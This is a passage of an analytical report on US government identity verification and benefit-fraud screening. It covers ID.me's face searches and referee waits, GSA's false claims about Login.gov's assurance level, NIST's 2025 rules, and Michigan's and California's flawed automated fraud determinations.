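By late January 2022 ID.me had run the search on 20.9 million accounts. If the false match rate *f* were one in a million, an applicant would match about 20 strangers in a database of 20 million. That rate is a hundred times stricter than the one Homeland Security asked for in its tests of one-to-one matching. Even if *f* were one in ten billion, the search would flag 20 honest applicants in every 10,000. ID.me reported flagging only 8 in 10,000, including actual fraudsters, so it must have used a very strict threshold or narrowed the search. A very strict threshold also misses more real duplicates.

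The rate of 8 in 10,000 implies roughly 17,000 flags. The search can't have flagged more honest people than that, but its error rate depends on how many of the 17,000 were innocent. ID.me's letters to Congress did not give that number, and the company conceded that it had no general data on the error rates of the software it bought. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how people get on a blocklist and how they can get off it. The ACLU's *Three Key Problems with the Government's Use of a Flawed Facial Recognition* added that the public had to take the company's word, because transparency rules for government agencies do not apply to a private firm.

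Several agencies managed without the search after asking ID.me to suspend it. By May 2022 the company had done so for the IRS, California's unemployment department and the patent office, and it said it had agreed to every such request.

### The tax agency's retreat

Most of the pressure on ID.me came from taxpayers, although unemployed people had been complaining for a year. In November 2021 the IRS (2021) announced that people would sign in to its online tools with an ID.me account, and that usernames from the old system would work only until summer 2022. The plan attracted little attention until January, when the security journalist Brian Krebs described trying to sign up in Krebs on Security (2022). ID.me's support staff sent him a link to a video interview, but he had to upload his documents again and then faced an estimated wait of 3 hours and 27 minutes.

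Hall's admission came a week later. Politicians of both parties objected to the plan. Republicans on the Senate Finance Committee wrote to the IRS on 3 February, according to Thomson Reuters' *Under Pressure from Congress, The IRS won’t use Facial Recognition*. On 7 February the IRS (2022) announced that it would "transition away" from third-party facial recognition for new accounts. People could still file returns and pay tax as usual.

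The retreat was only partial. Two weeks later, the IRS (2022) added a live video interview that required no biometric data, but it kept ID.me's selfie check as an option. It also planned to introduce Login.gov after the filing season. A revised contract required ID.me to stop the one-to-many search for IRS users and, by 11 March, to destroy the selfies and videos it already held. The company would confirm the deletions itself each quarter and could keep biometric data it considered suspicious.

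That exception troubled the House Oversight Committee (2022), which believed that ID.me often mistook honest people for fraudsters. Nearly seven million people had handed over biometric data by February, and ID.me counted 17.1 million for the IRS in a later list of its contracts. The IRS did not abandon the company, contrary to some press reports. GovCon Wire reported that the agency later signed an agreement with ID.me worth up to $1 billion, with orders possible until December 2030.

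### The House inquiry and the waits for video interviews

Two Democratic committee chairs, Carolyn Maloney and James Clyburn, opened an inquiry into ID.me on 14 April 2022. They asked for contracts, error rates, complaints and waiting times. That November, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published their findings in a press release, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), with the company's letters and data attached.

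The strongest evidence came from ID.me's own records. ID.me gave the committees its average waits for a trusted referee, counted from the moment a user had uploaded every document to the start of the call. A selection shows how sharply they rose and fell:

| Average wait in minutes | Jan 2021 | Apr 2021 | Jul 2021 | Jan 2022 | Mar 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 176 | 253 | 3 | 99 | 25 |
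| Florida | 134 | 249 | 2 | 93 | 26 |
| North Dakota | 174 | 575 | 3 | 89 | 24 |
| New Jersey | – | 6 | 3 | 95 | 26 |
| Mississippi | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In April 2021 the average wait for a referee was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states with figures, and more than nine and a half hours in North Dakota. These averages exclude people who never reached a referee, such as those who gave up after five hours or whose library computer session ran out. ID.me offered no callbacks and had stopped taking appointments because it found that they were "hindering efficiency". Appointments would have let people wait away from the screen, even if they might not have shortened the queue.

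ID.me gave the IRS a much lower figure when the agency was considering the company for a tax credit portal. The minutes of an April 2021 meeting record ID.me putting the wait for a video call at "about 2 hours as of today". The committees concluded that this misled the agency, since the typical state average that month was more than twice as long and North Dakota's was nearly five times as long. The comparison is slightly unfair, because it sets one day's figure against monthly averages. Waits did fall to around two and a half hours in most states in May. Still, an official who heard "about 2 hours" would not have learned that people in most of the company's states were waiting half a working day in April.

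The committees' explanation for New Jersey's average wait of only six minutes was less convincing. They called it the shortest of any state and credited an in-person service run by another company, but ID.me's table puts Mississippi's average at one minute. ID.me also wrote that its own in-person option in New Jersey began only in November 2021. Two months later, New Jersey claimants were waiting 95 minutes for a video call, about as long as people elsewhere. In-person checks help people without a computer or smartphone, but New Jersey's figures do not show that they shorten video queues.

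ID.me did not dispute the waits. Its spokesman called them "short-lived and temporary and caused by historic fraud", according to Journal of Accountancy's *Congressional report criticizes contractor used by IRS during pandemic* (2022), and said waits were generally under 30 minutes outside "specific episodes". The table partly supports this. By July 2021 the average wait was five minutes or less in every state, and it stayed below half an hour for the rest of that year.

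Long waits were not rare, though. In Texas, the average wait was over an hour in eight of the 17 months with figures and under 30 minutes in seven. Waits there had already passed an hour and a half in November 2020, and they rose again in January and February 2022. In New York, waits often exceeded an hour between May and August 2022, according to state records published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2024).

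Fraud probably lengthened the queue. Many states sent ID.me the claims they already suspected, and thieves who failed the selfie check could try a video call. But the company was also signing up new states while the queues were long. Kentucky, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Missouri, Oregon and Virginia have contracts dated February or March 2021, just before the worst month. Average waits in most states rose and fell together, which suggests that their claimants were waiting for the same pool of referees. If so, each new contract would have lengthened the wait for everyone unless the company hired referees fast enough.

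### Software, staffing and candour

Critics often took the queues as proof that face recognition did not work. In Gizmodo's *House Committees Slam ID.me for ‘Baseless’ Unemployment Fraud Claims*, Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project argued that the "absurd" waits showed there was nothing accurate about the technology. The committees encouraged this view when they wrote that 10 to 15 per cent of users could not verify with the company's "automated facial recognition technology".

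ID.me had given the committees a different answer, saying that 10 to 15 per cent of verifications did not go through the self-service route. That route also checked financial and phone records, so a claimant with a new surname or a thin credit file could fail despite a perfect selfie match and join the same queue as someone whose selfie had failed. IRS officials gave the House Oversight Committee (2022) a similar figure, 13 per cent of users since June 2021, which also did not separate out face-matching failures.

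The waits depended on how many referees ID.me employed for the number of people it sent them, so the length of the queue is weak evidence of how accurate the software was. A better face matcher would have sent fewer people to the referees, but nobody has published how many fewer.

There is little direct evidence about the software from either side. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future told Gizmodo that the algorithm could not accurately identify Black and Brown faces, but she cited no test of ID.me's system. In two analyses of its self-service route, ID.me found no statistically significant link between failing and skin tone. Too small a sample can also produce that result, and the company had not released its evidence for public review when the inquiry opened.

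ID.me also cited the strong NIST results of Paravision, which supplied its one-to-one matching by 2022. But ID.me had previously used Amazon's software for that step, and it did not state in its letter when it switched. Paravision's scores may therefore be irrelevant to the software that many pandemic claimants faced.

Some claimants had trouble before they reached the face-matching step, so more accurate matching would not have helped them. In 2021, about 15 per cent of American adults had no smartphone, and 23 per cent had no desktop or laptop computer.

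ID.me's own figures could also mislead. It reported that 85 to 90 per cent of "users who verify" did so by self-service within minutes, which excludes everyone who never verified. NYCLU found that significant numbers of New York applicants failed the online face check and abandoned the attempt between February and August 2021. ID.me nevertheless assured Oregon officials that "no legitimate users are ever blocked from verifying", because anyone who failed the automated check could speak to a referee. This may have been true in a narrow sense, since the company denied a credential only after a referee could not confirm the person's documents. But a claimant who could not wait four hours for a referee still went without benefits.

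### The $400 billion claim

In June 2021 Hall told Axios that America had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims, and that thieves might have taken as much as half of all the money paid. The figure spread widely, and the committees repeatedly asked how he had reached it. ID.me cited statements by officials, estimates by outside analysts and its own observation that claims fell sharply when states introduced its checks, but it gave no calculation.

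Most of the estimates ID.me named did not support Hall's $400 billion figure, and all of them came out after he had spoken. The closest was $357 billion, published in July 2021 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which had relied on ID.me's own figure. The company also cited testimony by the Labor Department's inspector general, who estimated that at least $163 billion could have been paid improperly. That estimate includes more than fraud and is still well under half of Hall's figure.

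The committees compared Hall's $400 billion with the inspector general's figure of $45.7 billion in potential fraud and concluded that he had overstated the loss nearly tenfold. ID.me called the criticism "premature". That was partly fair, because GAO's 2023 estimate of $100 billion to $135 billion was more than twice the inspector general's figure, but Hall's figure was still three to four times GAO's. His February 2021 estimate of $100 billion was much closer.

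The committees also suspected a commercial motive. ID.me announced $100 million of new investment less than two months after Hall's first estimate and another $100 million three months after he raised the estimate to $400 billion. Hall replied on LinkedIn that 43 agencies had chosen the company before he gave the higher estimate. ID.me's list of contracts mostly supports this. About 35 of the 44 entries, including nearly all the large ones, predate June 2021. The claim may still have helped the company attract investors and renew contracts, but the timing alone doesn't show what Hall intended.

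ID.me's estimates of the fraud it prevented are just as hard to check. In April 2022 it said four states credited it with stopping $210 billion, according to Biometric Update's *US oversight committee wants answers on ID.me biometric accuracy, contracts and more*. A month later it said five states credited it with $238 billion. Both figures are larger than GAO's estimate of all the unemployment fraud that succeeded. Estimating prevented fraud requires assuming how many of the people who dropped out were thieves and how many weeks of benefits each would have drawn. As the Florida and Georgia pilots showed, nobody knew how many of those people were genuine.

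The checks did stop thieves. ID.me told states that it had seen people wearing masks in 2 to 2.5 per cent of claims in November and December 2020, and an honest claimant has no reason to wear one. To show why the one-to-many search was needed, Hall cited a New Jersey man whom prosecutors had just charged with stealing nearly $1 million in unemployment benefits after getting past ID.me's verification.

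## Login.gov and the assurance level it did not meet

While ID.me was falsely denying that it ran a face search, GSA officials were charging agencies for Login.gov and claiming that it met Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2). IAL2 required comparing applicants with the photos on their documents, which Login.gov never did.

### What the 2017 rules required

Under the 2017 edition of NIST's guidelines, a provider working at IAL2 had to collect evidence such as a driver's licence, check that it was genuine, and compare the applicant with the strongest piece of it. A person could do this by looking at the applicant and the photograph, or software could compare a biometric sample, usually a selfie. Login.gov verified people online without staff, so only a biometric comparison would have satisfied the rules.

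Login.gov's other checks authenticated the licence, compared the typed details with records and sent a code to a phone registered to the applicant. A gang with a list of stolen Social Security numbers would have struggled to get a phone in each victim's name. But a man who had his mother's licence and phone could have passed all of these checks, though a selfie check would probably have stopped him.

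The 2017 scale had no level that described this service. IAL1 required no evidence and IAL2 required the comparison, so a provider that met most of the IAL2 requirements could truthfully claim only IAL1.

Federal agencies had strong reasons to accept GSA's claim that Login.gov met IAL2. In May 2019 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for the federal government, ordered them to follow NIST's guidelines and to use shared services such as GSA's where available. An agency that bought IAL2 services from Login.gov appeared to be following both instructions.

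### What the inspector general found

GSA's inspector general concluded in a March 2023 evaluation, *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*, that Login.gov had never met IAL2. She summarised the evaluation for a House subcommittee later that month in *The Technical and Operational Capabilities of Login.gov* (Ochoa, 2023).

Between September 2018 and January 2022, GSA signed agreements with other agencies in which it claimed that Login.gov met or was consistent with the standard. GSA started charging for IAL2 in 2019 and billed 22 agencies more than $10 million. That sum includes other services those agencies bought, so they presumably paid less for IAL2 alone.

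In its September 2021 application to the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for replacing old government computer systems, GSA also claimed that Login.gov complied with the IAL2 standard. The fund's board, which includes GSA, awarded just over $187 million.

GSA finally told its customers on 3 February 2022 that Login.gov did not comply. It attributed this to its decision not to use face recognition, which gave customers good reason to think that Login.gov had complied until then. Four days later, GSA's deputy administrator told the board that the application contained statements that "could be interpreted to say" that Login.gov met the guidelines, although the application had said so outright. GSA kept billing agencies for IAL2 after the notice.

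The notice came in the same month that the IRS was retreating from ID.me and planning to add Login.gov as an alternative, though GSA had just admitted that Login.gov fell short of the standard.

### How the claim lasted more than three years

Login.gov opened in April 2017, two months before NIST published the guidelines that GSA would later claim it met. GAO found that in 2019 GSA's chief information officer wrote in the system's security authorisation that it could support either IAL1 or IAL2. Staff who drafted later agreements may have relied on that statement in good faith, but this can't be the whole explanation, because officials learned in 2020 that IAL2 was not available and continued to charge for it.

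Ochoa blamed weak management. Login.gov belonged to GSA's Technology Transformation Services. The division's former director told Ochoa's office that the team had a lot of autonomy and saw little need to take decisions to senior leaders. One person who worked on Login.gov said "no one was at the wheel" for decisions about IAL2. The Federal Acquisition Service, which was supposed to supervise the division, had no clear policies or checks for the programme. Its commissioner acknowledged a long-standing culture of treating oversight as a burden. The inspector general had reported serious management problems in 2016 and 2017 at 18F, the software group that started Login.gov, and GSA had promised to fix them.

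Customer agencies could not easily discover that Login.gov did not meet the assurance level, because no outside auditor had certified the service. Anyone who signed up could see that it never asked for a selfie, but only an official who knew NIST's rules well would have understood why that mattered.

On 24 June 2021 the director of Technology Transformation Services announced internally that the division would suspend work on the biometric comparison because of worries that face recognition discriminated. These worries explain why the division stopped trying to make GSA's claim of compliance true, but not how the false claim began, since GSA had already been making it for almost three years. Seven months later, the worries also gave GSA a respectable explanation to offer its customers.

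### The 2025 revision and its routes without a face match

The fourth revision of NIST's guidelines, published in July 2025, made it easier to reach IAL2 without face-matching software. According to NIST, the revision took nearly four years and received almost 6,000 public comments.

The revised rules grade evidence by strength. A provider must collect one "superior" piece, two "strong" pieces, or one strong and one "fair" piece. Superior evidence contains data that its issuer has digitally signed, such as the data on an electronic passport's chip. Strong evidence, such as a state driver's licence, has the holder's photograph on it and comes from an issuer under public oversight. A mobile phone account can count as fair evidence. The provider must establish that each piece is authentic and confirm details such as the name and a government identifier with the issuer or another reliable source.

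NIST then requires the provider to link the evidence to the applicant through a biometric, non-biometric or digital evidence pathway. The biometric pathway uses the automated comparison that Login.gov lacked. On the non-biometric pathway, a trained person compares the applicant's face with the photo, live or from a recording, or the provider posts a code to the address on the document. The applicant normally has up to 21 days to enter the code. On the digital evidence pathway, the applicant shows that they control an account or a digital credential, for example by signing in to an online bank account. Questions about past addresses or loans do not count as verification on any pathway.

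Login.gov's old process would still fall short of IAL2 under these rules, but by less. A code sent to a phone now verifies the phone account but not the licence. Posting a second code to the address on the licence would close that gap without a camera. The old process also resembles the new IAL1, which requires one piece of evidence and accepts a returned code as proof of ownership.

NIST warns that relatives can intercept a letter and that criminals can have mail forwarded, so a letter would do little to stop the man with his mother's licence. It does slow down thieves who work in bulk, but it also delays honest applicants, and several days is a long wait for someone who has just lost a job.

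Some of the new rules address the problems at ID.me. Providers must publish every use of biometrics and get the applicant's explicit consent. They may still search a face against a database to find duplicates, but the search may wrongly match no more than one person in 1,000, and a human must review a match before the provider turns anyone away. ID.me's search flagged 8 in 10,000 users in total, so it would have met the numerical limit, but the company's public denials that it ran the search would have broken the disclosure rule.

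NIST also added rules on injection attacks, in which a criminal feeds forged images or video into the connection in place of the camera's feed. Providers must look for signs of a virtual camera and check the images and video they receive for manipulation. In video interviews, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between their face and the camera. NIST concedes that these measures will not stop every such attack.

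### Declining face matching and hiding the decision

GSA had a reasonable case for leaving out face matching in 2021. A 2019 NIST study had found that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, and there was little public evidence about how complete identity-proofing products treated different groups. GSA's later study with Clarkson University found a racial gap larger than the margin of error in one of five products. This suggests that the worry was justified for some products and that careful buying could reduce the disparity. NIST accepted other pathways in 2025, which also supports the view that an agency can verify people rigorously without face matching.

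However, the decision left people more exposed to impostors who knew them or had their documents. Login.gov was still unfair, because its remaining checks worked against people with prepaid phones, recent name changes or thin credit files. GSA could have met the 2017 standard by having staff compare faces by eye, although ID.me's queues show how badly that can go when too few staff are available.

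There was no similar excuse for keeping the decision from customers. GAO explains that NIST recommends choosing an assurance level based on the harm an impostor could do. An agency that believed it already had IAL2 had no reason to add its own check, limit what users could see online or buy the service elsewhere, as it could have done if it had known that Login.gov made no comparison.

Agencies act on the difference when they know about it. The Small Business Administration paused its plans to use Login.gov after the inspector general's report. The Treasury told GAO that it used Login.gov for about 10 public applications at IAL1 and ID.me for about 15 at IAL2, because relying on Login.gov at the higher level would expose it to cybercriminals. The Environmental Protection Agency made the same split between Login.gov and LexisNexis, and the Justice Department used Okta because it needed a higher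 level.

GSA's secrecy also weakened the argument against face matching. If GSA had announced its reasons in June 2021, Congress and the agencies could have debated them, with a working alternative to examine, seven months before the dispute over ID.me and the IRS. Instead, GSA raised its concern about bias when it needed to explain a false claim, which made the concern easier for critics to dismiss.

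It remains unknown how many impostors got through because of the missing comparison. Ochoa gave Congress figures for the money GSA billed and raised, but none for fraud.

### The repairs

GSA's general counsel notified the agency's inspector general of possible misconduct in April 2022, which started the evaluation. GSA deserves some credit for reporting itself, although it did so two months after the misleading notice to customers and about two years after officials had learned of the problem.

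The inspector general made five recommendations, including a review of the IAL2 bills and a policy of telling each customer plainly whether Login.gov met the standard. GSA accepted them all. MeriTalk reported that Sonny Hashmi, the commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, called the misrepresentations "absolutely unacceptable" at the House hearing in March 2023. GSA corrected its websites to offer only IAL1 and began adding the missing comparison.

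GSA began with in-person checks. From January to March 2024 it ran a pilot that let users choose from the start to verify their identity at a post office, where a clerk compares the person with the photo on their ID. Login.gov had previously offered this option only to people whose ID photos failed to upload. It verified 48,505 people during the pilot, including 1,138 in person, of whom 639 had chosen the post office at the start. GSA made the choice permanent in April 2024.

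Login.gov began piloting selfie matching in May 2024, and an independent assessor certified the face-matching option at IAL2 in October. GAO confirmed in March 2025 that the pilot was complete and Login.gov was offering the option to all users.

### What Login.gov's customers complained about

In October 2024, just as the certification came through, GAO published a report on what agencies thought of Login.gov. GAO interviewed officials at 24 large federal agencies. Twenty-one used the service, six of them alongside a commercial provider. Sixteen of the 21 said Login.gov had improved their operations, 11 said it had made things easier for users, and seven said it had saved money.

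| Complaint | Agencies (of 21) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Login.gov did not meet IAL2 | 12 | The Small Business Administration had to gather more information on cost and security |
| Technical problems | 9 | The Labor Department could not see sign-ins as they happened |
| Uncertain costs | 8 | The Justice Department could not get prices for several years ahead |

These counts measure how many agencies raised each problem, but not how serious it was or how many members of the public it affected. The Small Business Administration reported that 30 to 40 per cent of its users failed to create an account, while the U.S. Agency for International Development complained that text-message codes did not reach staff in some countries. Each counts as one agency's technical problem. In a separate letter to GAO, the Department of Veterans Affairs noted that Login.gov did not fully comply with the law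 on making government technology accessible to disabled people. None of the three headline categories covers this problem, although it could keep a genuine veteran out.

GSA dealt with the complaints unevenly. A new pricing model took effect in July 2024, and GAO thought it should reduce uncertainty over costs. The certification addressed the complaint about IAL2. Progress on the technical problems was slower. In June 2025 GSA published a roadmap and pointed to an advisory group for customer agencies, where the Labor Department had already asked for a dashboard before GAO's 2024 report. GAO has closed its recommendations on completing the selfie pilot and learning from it, but lists the one on technical problems as partially addressed because GSA has not shown that it solved the specific problems or agreed on deadlines with the agencies concerned.

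### What an IAL2 label reveals about false rejections

For the 2024 certification, an auditor checked Login.gov's policies, processes and functions against NIST's 2017 requirements. The audit settled whether the service made the comparison at all, a question GSA had evaded. The certification gave agencies no figure for how many genuine people would fail.

Meeting the standard may even have increased that number. To reach IAL2 online, Login.gov added a selfie and a liveness check, and every extra step gives genuine applicants another chance to fail. The post office route may make up for some of this. The assurance levels describe how hard it should be for an impostor to get through, so a higher level does not mean a better service for honest claimants.

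The 2025 revision goes further and limits some errors directly. Its main numerical limits for an automated check are these:

| Step | Impostors or fakes let through | Genuine people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a document | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Comparing a selfie with the document photo | 1 in 10,000 or less | 1 in 100 or less |
| Checking that a live person is present | Under 7% of attacks | No limit |
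| Comparing details with records | No limit | No limit |

The limits on document checks would exclude some well-regarded products. Incode's software was one of the two best in Homeland Security's 2025 rally, but it accepted too many fake documents there to qualify. Microblink's was well within both limits. A provider can meet every limit in the table, however, and still reject many genuine people.

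Take a provider that performs exactly at the limits for documents and faces. Its document check passes 90 per cent of genuine applicants and its face match passes 99 per cent of those, so 89 per cent get through both. Suppose its liveness check does as well as the median active product in Homeland Security's demonstration, which accepted 85 per cent of genuine users:

0.90 × 0.99 × 0.85 ≈ 0.76

Now take a provider whose document check wrongly rejects 1 per cent, whose face match rejects 0.2 per cent and whose liveness check rejects nobody. Of 100,000 genuine claimants, it would reject about 1,200 and the weaker provider roughly 24,000, before any comparison of surnames or phone numbers with the records. The rules allow both providers to hold the same label, though the example is extreme and trusted referees would get some of the rejected claimants through.

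The fairness rule in NIST's revision has a similar gap. A biometric check may perform no more than 25 per cent worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole. For example, software that wrongly rejects 0.6 per cent of all users may wrongly reject no more than 0.75 per cent of older women. The rule does not cover document or records checks, so a product could comply even if people with old licences or recent name changes failed those checks far more often.

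Two other requirements should make the label more informative. Providers must test their software in realistic conditions, on the kinds of devices their users have, which could reveal failures in dim rooms and on older phones that laboratory tests miss. They must also publish the results, though a summary is enough for biometric tests. The 2019 order to federal agencies covers later editions of the guidelines, so these requirements will also apply to Login.gov.

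### Why Login.gov published no pass rate

GSA had not published Login.gov's pass rate, the share of people who start the checks and complete them. GAO's audit contains no overall figure either, although GSA collected much of the necessary data. For the selfie pilot, GSA planned to record daily how many users started the biometric step, how many selfies matched and how many users then finished. Its post office figures cover successes but not attempts, so a pass rate can't be calculated from them.

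GAO does not give a reason, but a likely one is that no rule required publication. Even the 2025 revision only recommends that providers measure their performance continuously. They must have a policy on reporting the results and show that policy to the agencies they serve, but they need not publish their pass rates.

GSA may also have feared that the figure would mislead. Suppose that 1,000 people start the process and 700 finish it. The other 300 might be 100 thieves, 80 people who gave up and 120 genuine applicants whom the software rejected, but the provider sees only 300 failures. A published rate of 70 per cent would look much worse than ID.me's 85 to 90 per cent, which left out everyone who never verified. Unless agencies insist on a common definition, a provider that counts honestly would look worse than one that doesn't.

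That argument is weaker for the agencies themselves, which could have read the figures with an explanation. The Labor Department asked for better monitoring tools, and GSA replied that it would consider them in future. After GAO's audit, GSA promised customers a portal with more information about usage and said it would work on raising success rates. The figures matter more since an August 2026 order made Login.gov the government's universal sign-on, because agencies now have less freedom to switch to another service if too many of their users fail.

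Even a complete pass rate would not show how many of the people who failed were genuine claimants and how many were identity thieves. GSA could find out how many genuine people Login.gov rejects by giving it the same test as the five commercial products in the Clarkson study.

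## Fraud scoring of unemployment and Social Security claims

Agencies still screen claims for fraud after claimants prove their identity to Login.gov or ID.me. This screening examines the claim instead of the person and often happens after benefits have begun. A claimant can pass every identity check and still lose her payments months later because software flagged something odd about her claim, such as the number of other claimants who gave the same address.

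### What goes into a fraud score

Many fraud signals come from comparing claims. Thieves who file in hundreds of stolen names have to collect the letters and debit cards somewhere, so an address that appears on many claims is suspicious. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, identified 26,000 such addresses in September 2020, according to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021). These addresses appeared on more than 555,000 claims, with over 1,700 at the most-used address. Shared devices and bank accounts are suspicious for the same reason. Legitimate claimants can also produce all these signals, because couples share bank accounts, library users share computers and shelter residents share an address.

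Other signals come from cross-matches, which compare claims with outside records. EDD checks claimants' Social Security numbers against the wages that employers report. An overlap can mean that a claimant has gone back to work without telling the agency, or that a thief has claimed in the name of someone who never lost their job. Both look the same in the data, so staff have to write to the employer to tell them apart. Between March and November 2020, this cross-match produced more than 840,000 overlaps, four times the total for 2019. Staff had dealt with 113,000 of them by the end of November, and payments continued on the rest until staff reviewed them.

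Some cross-matches are much less ambiguous. By 2016, 35 states compared claims with state prison records. California did not, and EDD later estimated that it had paid $810 million on about 45,000 claims in the names of prisoners.

Fraudcaster is a commercial scoring product from Pondera, now part of Thomson Reuters. According to EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, it scores each applicant or recipient using data from credit reporting agencies, data brokers, social media, location services and government records. The company says the scores are meant to help agencies decide which cases to investigate first. A wrong score used that way wastes an investigator's time, but if the agency stops payment because of it, the claimant may be unable to pay her rent.

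### Why a tool that works in a surge misfires in a calm year

How far an agency can trust a flag depends on three numbers. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of legitimate claims that it flags. The fraud rate, *p*, is the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Out of all claims, the tool flags a fraudulent portion *sp* and a legitimate portion *f*(1 − *p*). The share of flagged claims that are truly fraudulent is therefore:

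*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Take a tool that flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of legitimate ones, and run it on 10,000 claims at three different fraud rates:

| Fraud rate | Fraudulent claims flagged | Legitimate claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The software is the same in every row. As fraud becomes rarer, the number of false alarms rises only slightly, but the number of true detections, which used to be larger, falls sharply. To keep 89 per cent of flags correct at a fraud rate of 1 per cent, the agency would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.12 per cent without missing any more fraud.

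Estimates of fraud in a normal year vary with what the estimator counts. EDD reported that about 6 per cent of benefit payments in 2019 were fraudulent, compared with 10 to 27 per cent during the pandemic (Pacific Coast Business Times' *State ups unemployment fraud estimate into tens of billions*). The overpayments it had traced to fraud in 2019 came to 2.3 per cent of benefits. The non-partisan adviser to California's legislature counted claims instead of dollars and put fraud in the state's regular programme at probably less than 1 per cent (Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022)). All three normal-year figures fall near or between the two lower rows of the table.

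Like face-matching thresholds, settings chosen during the pandemic need revisiting. This is difficult because an agency cannot observe the fraud rate directly, and will overestimate the rate if it counts every flagged claim as fraud. The other two numbers also change, since thieves adjust their methods once they learn what triggers a flag. The Labor Department has told states to analyse whether their tools identified fraud correctly or flagged claimants wrongly, and whether they flag some groups more than others, according to a public-records request for the results (MuckRock's *Benefits fraud detection system studies*).

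### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), find people guilty of fraud. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the state had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a deep recession, and that its auditor had found the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency wanted software that would catch such cases cheaply.

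MiDAS was used to assess claimants' income and intent, not their identity. It checked for claims in which the claimant's and employer's information did not match, and it could issue a fraud finding with no employee involved, according to Michigan Public (2015). Claimants then faced a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. In 2014 the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average. Government Technology reported that MiDAS was also used to review old files, some from 2007.

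Much of the trouble arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a welder earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. His employer reports $7,800, which averages $600 a week over 13 weeks. The welder seems to have hidden $600 of earnings in every week he claimed, although he and his employer both told the truth. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed this method.

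Fraud also requires intent, and wage records contain no evidence of it. A claimant who misunderstood a question produces the same mismatch between claim and wage records as one who lied.

The state reviewed the findings in stages, with very different results:

| Review | Cases reviewed | Who made the original finding | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22,427 | Computer alone | 93% |
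| May 2017 (interim) | 14,454 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | 40,195 | Computer alone | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | 22,589 | Computer, then an investigator | 44% |

The famous figure of 93 per cent comes from the first row. Of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, the state had reviewed 22,427 and found that 20,965 were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*). The figure is accurate for that first batch but not for all the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which cover everyone who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. If its 40,195 computer-decided cases include the first batch, as seems likely, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the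 others, which lowered the overall rate to 85 per cent.

Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) mistakenly applied the 85 per cent figure to all 62,784 cases in the final review, including those that investigators had handled. Across both groups, there were about 44,100 reversals, or 70 per cent.

Cases that reached an investigator were reversed about half as often as those the computer decided alone. Some of that difference may come from the cases themselves, since the agency did not assign them at random and may have referred the stronger ones. Even with an investigator involved, 44 per cent of the findings were unsound, partly because staff worked from the same bad numbers as the computer. In its interim review, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan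 Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72 per cent of the reversals among staff-handled cases to the averaging of quarterly wages. Another 15 per cent came about because reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator could have done the first time.

A reversal did not always mean that the state owed the claimant money. In most of the cases it reversed, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Some of the welders had been overpaid. They may have owed the state a repayment, but they did not deserve a fourfold penalty and a record of fraud. For people who had not been overpaid, the agency was wrong about both the debt and the fraud.

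The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the decision to trained staff, who had to contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information (Cwiek 2016). It later refunded more than $20.8 million, and a court approved a further $20 million settlement in 2024. By then many of the accused had lost wages, tax refunds or homes.

The final review upheld 15 per cent of the computer's own findings, coincidentally the same share as in the 1 per cent row of the table above. The rarity of fraud was only part of Michigan's problem. The system also compared weekly claims with invented weekly wages, and a higher threshold would not have fixed that.

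### California's frozen cards and suspended claims

Before its errors in late 2020, California did too little to stop fraud for months. In the spring, two EDD employees were assigned to read daily reports of suspicious claims and stop the payments by hand. The reports listed more than 1,000 claims on each of the six days the state auditor sampled. EDD did not automate the process until late July. By December it had paid about $10.4 billion on some 597,000 claims from people whose identities it could not confirm. EDD had stopped using Pondera's software in 2016 because it cost about $2 million a year, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024), a hostile but detailed chronology.

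In September 2020, Bank of America, which issued the state's benefit debit cards, sent EDD a list of more than 309,000 accounts that it believed to be fraudulent. EDD agreed on 271,000 of them, added 73,000 of its own and told the bank to freeze all 344,000. Freezing a card is harsher than stopping the next payment because it also cuts the holder off from money already paid.

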